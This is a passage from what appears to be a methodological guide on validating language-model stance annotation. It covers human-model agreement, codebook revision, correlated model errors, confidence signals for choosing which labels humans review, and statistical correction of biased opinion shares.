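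The 165 American crowd workers each coded 20 texts from one study. They agreed with the students less than the models did (average alpha of 0.20 compared with 0.33), and the models were closer to the students in 11 of the 14 studies. The workers also disagreed more with each other on the texts that divided the models. The specialists' table doesn't show this pattern, but it covers only two of the studies.

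The study's design limits what its results mean for stance. The labels were yes or no, so the results can't show whether models confuse neutral texts with opinionated ones, the most common error of strong models on stance. None of the 14 tasks involves labeling a text's position on a named target. Negative campaigning comes closest, and the students agreed on it most, with an alpha of 0.87. With 100 texts per study, changing one label can also shift alpha a lot when few texts fit the concept.

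The students' lack of training probably matters most. In the summit coding scheme that Tai and Li cite, the trained team agreed far more than coders who had only the published rules. Nakamura and colleagues accept that a trained team would probably have agreed more than the students did. They compared models with people working from a page of instructions, and a well-trained team might do better than the models.

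They did repeat the comparison on three datasets with the original, more detailed codebooks. In one, coders sorted sentences from British party manifestos into economic policy, social policy or neither. The six original coders had an average alpha of 0.45 with each other, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 0.44 with them. The "neither" label makes this task somewhat closer to stance annotation.

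### What a clearer codebook changed

If the rules cause disagreement, better rules should reduce it. Nakamura and colleagues tested this on one study of the advice US presidents received during Cold War crises. Coders had to decide whether a text was mainly about an opponent's politics or about military matters, and many texts covered both. One of the three students wrote a longer codebook with clearer definitions, guidance for mixed cases and sample texts of each kind. The students and models then coded the same 100 texts again.

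Alpha among the students rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Several recent models reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with the students, but Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B did worse than before, perhaps because the longer instructions were harder to follow.

The students' improvement may partly reflect practice. They had already coded these texts once, and one of them had written the new rules. The crowd workers give a cleaner comparison, because Nakamura and colleagues assigned different people to the two codebooks at random. Disagreement among workers, on the same scale of 0 to 0.5, fell from 0.42 to 0.29 with the new codebook. Their agreement with the students rose from 60 to 66 per cent, but with only 20 texts, that rise could be chance.

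So some texts looked ambiguous only because the rule was incomplete. This suggests that adding a sentence about mixed posts or reported opinions to stance instructions could remove many mismatches, for people as well as models. It would not help with a pun, or with "Exactly what Dana said last night", because those texts lack the information the coder needs.

Higher agreement is not always an improvement, however. A rule to count every unclear post as opposition would make coders agree almost perfectly, but it would also inflate the number of opponents. Nakamura and colleagues also warn against forcing unclear texts into a category. A researcher who revises the codebook until agreement is high should check that the new rules still describe what the study set out to measure.

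### Four raters and a stance task

*Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) tests this on stance itself, using online discussions in which people from 38 US colleges debated proposals such as electing the president by popular vote. GPT-4o labelled 6,232 statements as opposing the proposal, neutral or supporting it. Four graduate students independently labelled 40 of the statements, using the neutral label for unclear and mixed statements as well as neutral ones.

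All four gave the same label to only 15 of the 40 statements, and at least three agreed on 26. Most of the disagreements were between neutral and one of the sides. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.56 when disagreements between support and opposition counted more than disagreements between either side and neutral. Fleiss' kappa, which treats all disagreements alike, was 0.40.

Goyal and colleagues then scored the labels 0, 1 and 2, set one rater aside and averaged the other three raters' scores. They compared GPT-4o and the excluded rater to see which was closer to this average. GPT-4o was closer in 36 of 160 comparisons, the rater was closer in 10, and the other 114 were ties. They report that GPT-4o matched or beat the rater in 94 per cent of comparisons, but most of these were ties.

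Scoring a labeller by its distance from the raters' average can also reward caution. Suppose opposition is coded as 0, neutral as 1 and support as 2. If two raters choose support and one chooses opposition, the average is 1.33, so the closest label is neutral, which none of them chose.

These counts do show that GPT-4o did well on the clear statements. When all four raters agree, the rater set aside matches the average, so a wrong label from GPT-4o loses all four comparisons for that statement. GPT-4o lost ten comparisons in total, so it mislabelled at most two of the 15 unanimous statements. Its prompt included six worked examples for each proposal, so this was not zero-shot labelling.

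Other stance comparisons are less favourable. In *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* (2026), two people judged whether sentences about the war in Ukraine expressed a stance towards anyone. They agreed on 86 per cent, with a kappa of 0.77. Their kappas with phi-4, a small Microsoft model, were only 0.62 and 0.58. Since the two people mostly agreed, ambiguous text can't explain the whole gap, and much of it is probably model error.

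In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), three people and three models rated the stance of 200 written responses. The average correlation was 0.77 among the people's ratings and 0.79 among the models'. The two groups were about equally consistent, but these figures don't show whether people and models gave the same ratings, because each correlation compares ratings only within one group.

### Equal agreement and unequal counts

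Even if a model agrees with people as well as people agree with each other, it may not be as good as they are at counting opinions. Suppose two coders and a model label 100 posts about the car ban as favour or not favour.

| Posts | Coder A | Coder B | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | favour | favour | favour |
| 10 | favour | not favour | favour |
| 10 | not favour | favour | favour |
| 10 | not favour | not favour | favour |
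| 50 | not favour | not favour | not favour |

The coders agree with each other on 80 posts, and the model agrees with each of them on 80. Kappa is higher between the model and each coder (0.60) than between the two coders (0.52). But each coder finds that 30 per cent of posts favour the ban, and the model finds 50 per cent. The coders' disagreements with each other cancel out in the count, but whenever the model disagrees with a coder, it labels the post as favouring the ban. Agreement scores like those of Nakamura and colleagues can't rule out this lean.

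Some of the model's extra favour labels may be defensible. On the 20 posts that divide the coders, the model always chooses the more favourable label, a consistent choice that a researcher could accept. Its favour labels on the ten posts that neither coder labelled favour are harder to defend. To see whether the model leans towards one stance, researchers can check the direction of the mismatches, first on texts where all the coders agree and then on the rest.

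High agreement can also hide a skew when one class is rare. Pramanik and colleagues had people and models label the same 500 Bengali comments for hate speech. The people labelled 9.2 per cent as hateful, and the models labelled 1.85 per cent on average. Two coders with these rates would agree on at least 89 per cent of the comments, because both label most comments as not hateful, yet the model's count of hateful comments would be about 80 per cent lower than the people's count. Stance labels can have the same problem, as with the neutral skew on abortion tweets, and Kotte therefore recommends checking the error rate of each class instead of average accuracy.

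Adding more models helps less than one might hope, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority choice of 100 people. If φ is the average correlation between the errors of two models, k models are worth about

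k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. Kohli measured φ at 0.39, so nine models were worth about 2.2 votes.

All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas Kohli calculates that they would all have been wrong on fewer than one if their errors were independent. About half of the wrong answers on these items were "contradiction", although this was the right label for only 16.5 per cent of the whole set. The models agreed unanimously on 319 items and were wrong on about 29 of them. A third of the items came from the set on which people disagreed most, so some of the "wrong" answers were probably minority readings. Even so, Kohli found that shared difficulty explained only 7 to 14 per cent of the shortfall, depending on how finely the items were grouped by difficulty.

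*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern on two sets of benchmark results. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on one set and 42 per cent on the other, at least roughly twice the rate expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common. Agreement between two strong models is therefore weaker evidence of a correct label than it seems, and it may become weaker as models improve.

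### When the human label is wrong

A mismatch can also mean that the text is clear, the model is right and the coder is wrong. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, checked for this in four datasets that record whether one text is factually consistent with another. They compared the original labels with the combined answer of four models on 160 examples from each dataset. Two of the authors then relabeled every example where the original label and the models' answer differed, without seeing either, and settled disagreements by discussion.

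The original label was wrong in 6 to 21 per cent of the examples, depending on the dataset, or 28 to 62 per cent of the mismatches. When the models were more than 95 per cent confident in a different label, the original was wrong more than two thirds of the time. The two authors did not reread examples where the models and the label agreed, so they would have missed errors shared by the models and the label. Consistency with a source is also easier to settle than stance, so more of the mismatches in stance data may come from ambiguity.

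Stance datasets contain plain mistakes. *Disagreement is Disappearing on U.S. Cable Debate Shows* (2025) used crowd workers to label agreement between speakers, and they often counted "mm-hm" and "yeah" as agreement, although the study's definition covered only substantive agreement. A model that followed the definition would have scored badly against those labels, so one author rechecked the ambiguous cases by hand.

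Agreement among judges doesn't guarantee a correct label. Li and Conrad cite the tweet "Only US citizens should be counted in the census" as one that the judges found obviously opposed to the citizenship question. But someone who wants only citizens counted would normally want the census to ask about citizenship. Either the judges or the write-up has the stance backwards, and if it was the judges, a model that correctly answered "favor" would have been marked wrong.

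Nakamura and colleagues argue that human labels should not automatically take precedence when a person and a model differ. This seems correct for any single mismatch, but the researcher still has to define the concept, and a model that consistently applies a slightly different one is not measuring what the study is about. To sort the mismatches, researchers can take a random sample, hide which label came from the model, and have a third person decide which label is defensible, or whether both are. This gives an estimate of how many mismatches in that collection are model errors, human errors and ambiguous texts.

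### Averaging human labels into one answer

Datasets usually combine several people's labels into one reference label by majority vote or averaging. This works well when the differences are mistakes. If three coders each label 80 per cent of texts correctly and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 90 per cent of the time. Nakamura and colleagues found that models agreed better with the students' majority label than with individual students, by 0.08 on the alpha scale. A majority vote among the models raised agreement by 0.07.

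When a text has two defensible readings, a majority vote records only the more popular one. Scoring against that label then counts the other reading as a model error, even when a third of the coders chose it.

Averaging can even produce a label that no judge gave. Under Li and Conrad's rule, a tweet that five judges place at 40 and five at −40 averages 0 and is labeled neutral, as is a tweet that all ten judges place at 0. The first might be a strongly worded pun and the second a news report. A model that labels the pun "favor" is marked wrong, although half the judges agree with it. Near a cut-off, one judge can change the label. If six judges choose 40 and four choose −10, the average is 20 and the label is "favor". If one of the six chooses 0 instead, the average is 16 and the label is neutral.

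This especially affects the measurement of neutral texts. A neutral class built from averages contains both texts without a stance and texts whose stance is disputed, so a low neutral score could mean the model finds opinions in news reports or picks a side in sarcastic posts. Adding a "mixed" or "unclear" label helps only if the coders choose it themselves.

The simplest remedy is to publish every coder's label with the dataset. Researchers can then report the model's results separately for texts on which the coders were unanimous, where most mismatches are real errors by the model or the coders, and for texts on which they split. On split texts, accuracy is less informative than how often the model chose a label that no coder gave and whether it leans towards one side more than the coders do. Nakamura and colleagues propose leaving ambiguous texts undecided in the opinion count and reporting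 a range.

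## Finding the labels that need human review

A researcher with 100,000 labelled posts can pay people to read perhaps 2,000 of them. If 15 per cent of the labels are wrong, a random 2,000 contains about 300 errors, and the readers spend most of their time confirming correct labels. Selective labelling is meant to direct their time to the labels most likely to be wrong. The researcher gives each label a risk score, keeps the labels with low scores and has people relabel the rest. Dropping the high-risk texts would be cheaper, but the stance counts would then cover only the easier texts, whose mix of stances may differ from that of the harder ones.

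### Coverage, the risk-coverage curve and AUROC

Coverage is the share of labels that the researcher keeps without review. A risk-coverage curve shows the error rate among the kept labels at each level of coverage. Suppose a model labels ten posts and gets three wrong. When all ten labels are sorted from the lowest risk score to the highest, the wrong ones come fourth, eighth and tenth. Keeping the first three labels gives 30 per cent coverage and no errors. Keeping five gives an error rate of 20 per cent, and keeping all ten gives 30 per cent.

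AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures the quality of the ranking as the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as half. The example has 3 × 7 = 21 pairs of one wrong and one correct label. The wrong label in tenth place scores higher than all seven correct labels, the one in eighth place scores higher than six, and the one in fourth place scores higher than three, so AUROC is 16/21, or 0.76. Random scores give about 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

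AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure calibration. A calibrated model is right about 80 per cent of the time when its confidence is 80 per cent. A model that labels three quarters of texts correctly and has 75 per cent confidence in every label is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for choosing which labels to review.

### Signals from the model that gave the label

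The simplest risk score is one minus the probability of the chosen label. If a model gives favour 0.55, neutral 0.40 and against 0.05, it chooses favour with a risk of 0.45.

Entropy uses all the label probabilities. It is −Σ p(y) log p(y), summed over the labels, and it is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when all are equally likely. The post above has an entropy of 0.85. A post with probabilities of 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20 has an entropy of 1.00, so it counts as riskier, although the chosen label is equally probable in both. Ranking by the gap between the top two labels reverses the order, because the gap is smaller for the first post.

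Farr, Cruickshank and colleagues (2024) compared several signals of a model's confidence in *LLM Confidence Evaluation Measures in Zero-Shot CSS Classification*, using three social-science tasks that included the 2016 stance tweets. They scored each signal by how quickly reviewers would find the errors by using it, on a scale where random review gets 50. The gap between the top two log probabilities averaged 64.2, and the raw probability of the top answer averaged 57.9. A model may put some probability on words that aren't labels, which lowers the raw probability even for an easy text but doesn't change the gap.

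A researcher can also show the model its own label, ask whether it is correct, and use the probability of the answer "true" as a confidence score. This method, P(True), did about as well as methods based on label probabilities in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Cook and Song, 2026). On five datasets covering topics, customer requests, sentiment and fact-checking, its mean AUROC was 0.74, compared with 0.74 to 0.77 for the label-probability methods.

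Commercial services often don't return probabilities. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, got no usable probabilities from any of the 19 language models they reached through such services. They asked the models to state their confidence from 0 to 100 instead, and the results varied widely. On the median task, Claude Opus 5 stated a confidence of at least 90 for 26 per cent of items and was right on 86 per cent of those. GPT-5.6 Luna did so for 86 per cent of items and was right on 64 per cent of those. DeepSeek V3.2 gave no usable number for 55 per cent of items.

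In Cook and Song's tests, stated confidence ranked labels less well than probabilities did, with a mean AUROC between 0.59 and 0.66. Asking for a phrase such as "very confident" improved calibration but worsened the ranking, probably because a five-step scale produces many ties. On the stance tweets, Farr and colleagues found GPT-4o's stated confidence almost as useful as its probability gap (66.3 against 67.1), while stated confidence from Llama 3.1 8B and Flan UL2 was close to chance. Stated confidence seems to be more useful when it comes from a stronger model.

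### Why repeated agreement is a weak sign

Another option that needs no probabilities is to label each text several times and see how often the label changes. *Automated Annotation with Generative AI Requires Validation* (2023) recommended this. With at least seven runs per text, the labels were identical for 85.1 per cent of texts, and accuracy on those was 19.4 percentage points higher than on the rest.

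That difference is large, but most of the errors are still among the consistent labels. If 90 per cent of the consistent labels were correct, 70.6 per cent of the inconsistent ones were. Out of every 100 texts, the consistent group would then contain 8.5 errors and the inconsistent group 4.4. A researcher who reviewed every inconsistent label but no others would miss about two thirds of the errors.

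Repeated runs draw from the same label probabilities, so they add no new information about the text. Suppose a model gives favour a probability of 0.95 for a cheerful post that takes no side. Five runs will all return favour 77 per cent of the time (0.95 to the fifth power). For a clear post where favour is correct and has a probability of 0.99, they will all return favour 95 per cent of the time. Five runs therefore usually fail to separate the two posts, even though the probabilities differ. Cook and Song got an AUROC of only 0.57 with ten runs.

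Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that a model repeats in all 15 samples, using trivia and science questions. A measure of disagreement among the answers detected errors that varied between samples with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but its AUROC for repeated errors was 0.36 to 0.54, which is about chance or worse. Larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones, so measuring disagreement may become less useful as models improve.

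### Disagreement between models

A second model may not repeat an error that the first makes consistently. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5 14B consistently gave a wrong answer, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake in only 9.6 per cent of cases. But those questions had countless possible wrong answers. A stance question has only two wrong labels, so two models that are both wrong will often agree, as the studies of correlated errors found. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) describes a production system that accepts a model's confident labels and sends the others to a person. If the person and the model disagree, a second person decides. The developers did not replace the second person with another model, because extra models usually repeated the first one's label.

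Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, estimated how much agreement is worth. If two models choose the same label with calibrated confidences c₁ and c₂, and their evidence is independent, the label is right with probability

c₁c₂ / (c₁c₂ + (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)).

If two models agree on a label with 0.80 confidence each, treating their evidence as independent gives a combined confidence of 0.94. On five benchmarks, including VAST and EZ-STANCE, the best-fitting weight on the combined log-odds had a median of 0.65, which lowers 0.94 to 0.86. The models had also read each other's reasons, so some of the overlap in their evidence comes from that exchange. The discount makes the confidence more realistic without changing which labels rank as riskiest.

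Combining the models' confidence improved the ranking on both stance datasets. Having the models debate and accepting their revised answers, without checking whether confidence had risen, lowered F1 by 6 points on VAST and 8 on EZ-STANCE. Instead of using debate, Farr and colleagues added up the probability gaps of the models that chose the same label. This was their best signal of errors on average, and for Flan UL2 on stance, reviewing the riskiest fifth of the texts found about half the errors.

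### A second model that grades the evidence

*B-CARE*, from October 2026, uses the second model as a verifier that never sees the label. Llama 3.3 70B reads the target and the text and grades the evidence for each stance from 0 (none) to 3 (strong and direct). The risk of a label is the highest grade among the other labels minus the grade of the chosen one:

risk = (best rival's evidence) − (chosen label's evidence).

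For example, the verifier might grade "The council votes on the Main Street car ban on Tuesday at seven" 1 for favour, 0 for against and 3 for neutral. The risk is then 3 − 1 = 2 if the labelling model chose favour, and 1 − 3 = −2 if it chose neutral. Risk scores run from −3 to 3, and people review the highest first. The verifier needs to grade each text only once, however many models have labelled it.

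Three open models with 14 to 27 billion parameters labelled 5,206 texts from four datasets: the SemEval tweets, COVID-19-Stance, P-Stance and a set about vaccines. The table shows AUROC averaged over the three models, and the share of all errors found by reviewing the riskiest 20 per cent of labels. Reviewing a random 20 per cent of labels would find 20 per cent of the errors on average.

| Signal | SemEval | Vaccines | COVID-19 | P-Stance | Mean AUROC | Errors found |
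|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label probability | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.719 | 37% |
| P(True) | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.685 | 33% |
| Five repeated samples | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.562 | 28% |
| Disagreement among the three models | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.656 | 37% |
| Graded evidence, label shown | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.710 | 39% |
| Graded evidence, label hidden | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.735 | 41% |

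Hiding the label helped in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, though in five of them the gain was small enough to be chance. A verifier that sees a label may find reasons for it, much as models do when they explain their own labels. Asking the verifier directly whether the label was right did much worse, with a mean of 0.638. The grades also matter, because flagging a label whenever another label had at least as much evidence, regardless of how much more, gave only 0.654.

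Graded evidence beat label probability by a small margin on average. It was clearly better in four of the 12 combinations, clearly worse in four and about equal in the rest. Much of its value seems to come from the use of a different and larger model, because the mean fell to 0.638 when the labelling models graded the evidence themselves. In a separate run, *B-CARE* also ranked labels by the probability that Llama 3.3 70B gave them, which worked equally well (0.761 against 0.760 for the grades). Graded evidence is therefore most useful when the verifier's probabilities aren't available. Nobody has shown that it works when the labelling model is stronger than the verifier, as GPT-5.6 would be here.

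### Why the best signal changes with the dataset

On SemEval, hidden-label grading and P(True) were far ahead of label probability. On COVID-19-Stance, label probability was ahead of both.

Ties explain part of the COVID-19 result. Half the labels got the lowest possible risk, −3, so the score couldn't rank them against each other. Pairs of wrong and correct labels with equal scores accounted for about 70 per cent of the gap between the score and the verifier's own probabilities. Using those probabilities to break the ties raised AUROC from 0.71–0.73 to 0.77–0.79. The verifier also found strong evidence for "against" in some texts that the labelling model had wrongly labelled "against", especially on face masks.

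The SemEval result is harder to explain. The dataset's annotators inferred many stances from indirect evidence, and the labelling models may have been confidently wrong on those tweets. Reviewers can't find such errors from a model's own probabilities, but they can find some by checking tweets that a second model labels differently.

A signal that works on one task can also fail on another. On a task about empathy in support conversations, Jev, the model that picks from a fixed list and returns a confidence score, gave 78 per cent of items a confidence of at least 0.9, but Ibrahim and Zaki found that only 38 per cent of those labels were right. On a task about features of Indian English, 92 per cent of its labels at that confidence were right. Ibrahim and Zaki conclude that researchers need a small hand-labelled set for each concept they measure, and the same applies to each new stance target.

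A few hundred hand-labelled texts are enough to rule out a poor signal for finding wrong labels, but too few to choose between good ones. With 300 texts, 45 of them wrongly labelled by the model, an AUROC of 0.73 is uncertain by about 0.09 either way. A sample of this size can show a difference between label probability and repeated sampling on COVID-19-Stance, but is too small to distinguish AUROCs of 0.735 and 0.719.

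A plain average of the rankings from graded evidence and entropy had a mean AUROC of 0.760 in the *B-CARE* tests, better than either signal alone, though worse than graded evidence on SemEval for all three models. The two signals often flag different errors. Of all the errors in either signal's riskiest 20 per cent, only about 41 per cent appeared in both.

### Deciding where to stop

A ranking doesn't determine how many labels are safe to keep. Researchers often pick a cut-off such as 90 per cent confidence, but as Jev's results show, the accuracy above that line can be anything. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees*, set the cut-off from hand-labelled data so that the expected error rate among the kept labels stays below a chosen level α. The procedure has three steps:

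1. Hand-label a random sample of n texts and count the n₀ that the model labelled wrongly.
2. For each of the other m labels, calculate p, which is roughly the share of those known errors that have a lower risk score. A small p means that the label looks safer than almost all the known errors.
3. Sort the labels by p and keep the first j, where j is the largest number for which the jth value of p is at most α × (j/m) × (n + 1)/(n₀ + 1).

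Suppose the sample has 199 texts and 39 errors, so the last factor is 200/40, or 5. With α at 5 per cent, the researcher can keep half the labels if half of them have a p of 0.125 or less. About 20 per cent of all labels are wrong, and an eighth of those have a p that low, so the wrong labels kept are 2.5 per cent of all labels, or 5 per cent of the labels kept.

Huang and colleagues' method had an error rate of 4.7 per cent on one set of maths problems with a 5 per cent target, while a competing method had 11.3 per cent. They tested it on images, exam questions and maths, not on stance. The guarantee holds on average over repeated samples, and only if the hand-labelled texts come from the same collection as the rest. It also covers only the total number of errors. If all the errors among the kept labels were neutral posts labelled favour, the opinion count would be biased even if the guarantee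 held. When the signal is weak, the method remains valid but keeps few labels.

### What a review budget can buy

The three labelling models in the *B-CARE* tests were wrong on about 27 per cent of texts. At that rate, 1,000 labels contain about 270 errors. Reviewers who check the riskiest 200 labels find about 111 of these errors, compared with 54 if they check a random 200. If they correct all 111, the error rate falls to 16 per cent.

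About 159 of the 800 unreviewed labels, or one in five, are still wrong. Even a perfect ranking would leave 70 errors, because 200 reviews can't correct more than 200 labels. When a fifth of the labels are reviewed and this many are wrong, a better model or prompt will probably improve accuracy more than a better risk score.

Some of the review can go to a stronger model instead of people. Ibrahim and Zaki kept Jev's labels when its confidence was at least 0.8 and sent the rest to Gemini 3.8 Flash. This cost 56 per cent as much as using Gemini alone but was no more accurate, with a median accuracy of 67.4 per cent compared with Gemini's 67.8.

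The calculation above also assumes that reviewers are always right, and *B-CARE* did not test what people do with the labels it flags. The riskiest texts probably include many ambiguous ones, where a single reviewer may just replace one defensible reading with another. Having two people read each flagged text, with an "unclear" option, doubles the reviewing work but shows which texts have no single right label.

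Reviewers should label the text without seeing the model's answer, for the same reason that the verifier does better without seeing it. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), a method for annotating historical documents, cites evidence that people who see a model's label tend to defer to it and don't work any faster. Its own reviewers see two conflicting model outputs instead of one suggestion.

Reviewing only the labels with high risk scores can't find errors that get low scores. If the labelling model and the verifier both treat news of a petition against the car ban as opposition to it, every such post gets a low risk score and its wrong label stays in the count. The error rate among the reviewed labels can't be applied to the rest either. In the example above, it is 55 per cent for the reviewed labels and 20 per cent for the others. To find errors that both models share, the researcher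 has to use part of the review budget to check a random sample of the low-risk labels.

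## What labelling errors do to measured opinion, and how to correct for them

Some wrong labels remain in the count even after people have checked the riskiest ones. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in a total, so their effect on the published figure depends more on their direction than on their number.

### Errors that cancel

This cancellation occurred in real data with Zephyr, one of the models that Kotte tested. Under the plain prompt, Zephyr sorted 500 tweets into hateful and harmless. According to the reference labels, 215 of the tweets (43.0 per cent) were hateful. Zephyr missed 68 of these (31.6 per cent) and flagged 68 of the 285 harmless ones (23.9 per cent). It therefore estimated the share of hateful tweets at exactly 43.0 per cent, although 136 of its 500 labels were wrong.

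The totals matched by luck, and anyone who compared only those would have approved the model. Zephyr's estimates under Kotte's other three prompts were 36.6, 40.4 and 47.0 per cent.

A different mix of tweets would also break it. Let p be the true share of hateful tweets, h the hit rate (the share of hateful tweets that the model flags) and f the false-positive rate (the share of harmless tweets that it flags). The observed share is then

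o = h × p + f × (1 − p).

For Zephyr, h is 0.684 and f is 0.239. If 10 per cent of the tweets were hateful, Zephyr would label 28 per cent as hateful, and if 70 per cent were, it would label 55 per cent. Its estimate is right only when the true share is near 43 per cent. If the true share rose from 43 to 70 per cent, Zephyr's estimate would rise by 12 points instead of 27. The forced-choice formula given earlier is the special case in which the model labels every opinionated text correctly.

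### Differences between groups and regression coefficients

Many studies compare groups, such as younger and older residents. If the model has the same error rates for both groups, A and B, subtracting one observed share from the other gives

o_A − o_B = (h − f) × (p_A − p_B).

With Zephyr's rates, h − f is 0.445, so a true difference of 20 points shows up as about 9. The direction is still right, but a small study could miss the difference.

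If the model's error rates differ between the groups, measured support can differ even when actual support is the same. Suppose 40 per cent of posts in each group support the car ban. The model recognises 80 per cent of younger residents' supportive posts and wrongly labels 10 per cent of their other posts as favour. For older residents, who perhaps write more indirectly, these rates are 60 and 5 per cent. Measured support is then 38 per cent among younger residents and 27 per cent among older ones, a gap of 11 points.

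The same bias arises in a regression. With one predictor x, the coefficient estimated from model labels equals the true coefficient plus the coefficient from regressing the model's error (its label minus the correct one) on x. In the example, the error averages −2 points for younger residents and −13 for older ones, and this difference accounts for the whole gap. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) makes this argument about a model that looks for adverse events in patients' records. The model's error rate must be the same for patients who had the event and those who did not, for both treatment groups, and for short and long hospital stays. Different models make different errors, so the coefficient also depends on which model the researcher chose.

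Collecting more posts only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value. With 5,000 posts from each age group, the false 11-point gap has a standard error of about one point, so it looks highly statistically significant.

Even a highly accurate model can produce a large bias of this kind if one group is small. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that a model with 95 per cent accuracy can cause "arbitrary bias" if its errors are related to the variables under study. That is an overstatement for two groups of equal size. With 1,000 posts in each, 95 per cent accuracy leaves 100 errors, which can move the difference between the groups by at most ten percentage points. But if one group wrote only 5 per cent of the posts, the model could mislabel all of them and still be 95 per cent accurate.

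Shortcuts in creating reference labels can introduce such errors. Griswold, Robbins and Pollard (2025), in *Stay Tuned*, collected 20,442 tweets by members of the US Congress that mentioned Biden or Trump. They labelled a tweet positive if its author belonged to the candidate's party and negative otherwise. Models tuned on such labels did better than untuned models but worse than models tuned on hand-coded tweets. But the rule labels every tweet by its author's party, even a reminder of when a debate starts. A model that learned this rule would exaggerate the difference between the parties.

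The label can also be the predictor, as when a researcher asks whether hateful tweets get more replies. Of the 215 tweets that Zephyr flagged, 68.4 per cent were hateful, as were 23.9 per cent of those it didn't flag. If hateful tweets get ten more replies on average, and Zephyr's mistakes are unrelated to replies, the flagged tweets will average only 10 × (0.684 − 0.239), or about 4.5, more replies than the others, which is less than half the true difference even though Zephyr's total is exactly right.

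### How often the conclusions change

A team of researchers tested how often model labels lead to a different conclusion from human labels. They had 18 models label the texts from 37 annotation tasks in 21 published datasets, using at least five prompts for each task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label was more common in one of two groups of texts, such as tweets with and without a certain word. For each hypothesis, they ran the same regression with the human labels and again with the model's. They counted the model's result as wrong if it showed a significant difference that the human labels didn't, missed a significant difference that the human labels showed, or reversed the direction of the difference.

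GPT-4o, the best of the 18 models, produced a false difference in 26 per cent of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o missed it 32 per cent of the time and reversed it 4 per cent of the time. Its overall risk of error, the average of 26 and 36 per cent, was 31 per cent. The smallest models had a risk of about 50 per cent, close to the 53 per cent for labels assigned at random. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated size of the difference was wrong by about 40 per cent on average.

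Two of the tasks were about stance. One used 1,793 passages from news articles, each of which agrees, disagrees or is neutral on whether global warming is a serious concern. The other used the filtered set of 557 tweets on Section 230 described earlier. The table shows the percentage of wrong conclusions, averaged as above.

| Model | Climate passages | Section 230 tweets | All 37 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
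| GPT-4o | 23 | 25 | 31 |
| GPT-4o mini | 17 | 28 | 33 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30 | 22 | 32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 30 | 37 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58 | 52 | 50 |

All but the smallest of these models did better on stance than on the average task, but the team had removed the hardest texts, those that human coders disagreed on. It kept a climate passage only if at least five of its eight crowd workers gave the same label. Search results contain many hard texts, so the risk of a wrong conclusion could be higher there. But the newest of the 18 models dates from 2025, and risk generally fell as accuracy rose, so current models may do better. Even accurate labels can mislead, though. In one task about whether a school essay mentions being a housewife, labels with an F1 of 0.93 led to the wrong conclusion half the time.

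*Language Model Hacking*, a blog post that responds to the study, accepts that conclusions vary widely with the choice of model and prompt but questions how the team counted wrong conclusions. The team treated the human labels as correct, although a strong model may be more reliable than a crowd worker. They also generated many of the hypotheses automatically, by splitting the texts by length or by whether they contained a common word. That word can influence the model's label, which creates a link between label and group. All 25 hypotheses for each stance task were generated automatically, so this objection applies fully to the stance figures above. The post suggests more emphasis on random splits, where any difference must be due to chance.

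The team reports that prompt choices explain less than 1 per cent of the variance in wrong conclusions. Prompts can matter more than this suggests, because the figure covers only two features, whether the prompt contained examples and whether it was detailed. It is also a share of the variance that the team's statistical model could explain, which was 15 per cent of the total. On the same tasks, a model's best and worst prompts differed by more than ten points of F1 on average. A researcher free to pick any combination of model and prompt could find a significant difference in 94 per cent of the cases where the human labels showed none, and in 70 per cent when choosing only among the seven best models.

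The team also found no significant link between how well human coders agreed on a task and how often models led to wrong conclusions on it. But a link would have been hard to detect, because most tasks with an agreement score had a perfect one after the filtering. The blog post describes these scores as hard to believe. The result shows that unanimous human labels don't guarantee that a model will lead to correct conclusions. It can't show whether ambiguous texts raise the risk, because the team had removed most of them.

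### Correcting a share with known error rates

If the researcher knows the hit rate and the false-positive rate, the formula for the observed share can be solved for the true one:

p = (o − f) / (h − f).

Suppose a model labels 40 per cent of posts as favour. A hand-labelled sample shows that it correctly labels 60 per cent of the favourable posts and wrongly labels 5 per cent of the others as favour. The true share is then (0.40 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05), or about 64 per cent. Epidemiologists use the same correction for medical tests that miss some people who have a disease and wrongly flag some who don't.

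With three labels there are three equations. In the Main Street table in the first section, the model labelled 8 of 10 favourable posts, 1 of 30 opposing posts and 11 of 60 neutral posts as favour. If F, A and N are the true shares in a larger collection from the same source, the observed favour share is

0.80F + 0.03A + 0.18N,

and the table gives similar equations for against and neutral. If the model labels the larger collection 30 per cent favour, 30 per cent against and 40 per cent neutral, solving the equations gives true shares of about 25, 26 and 48 per cent.

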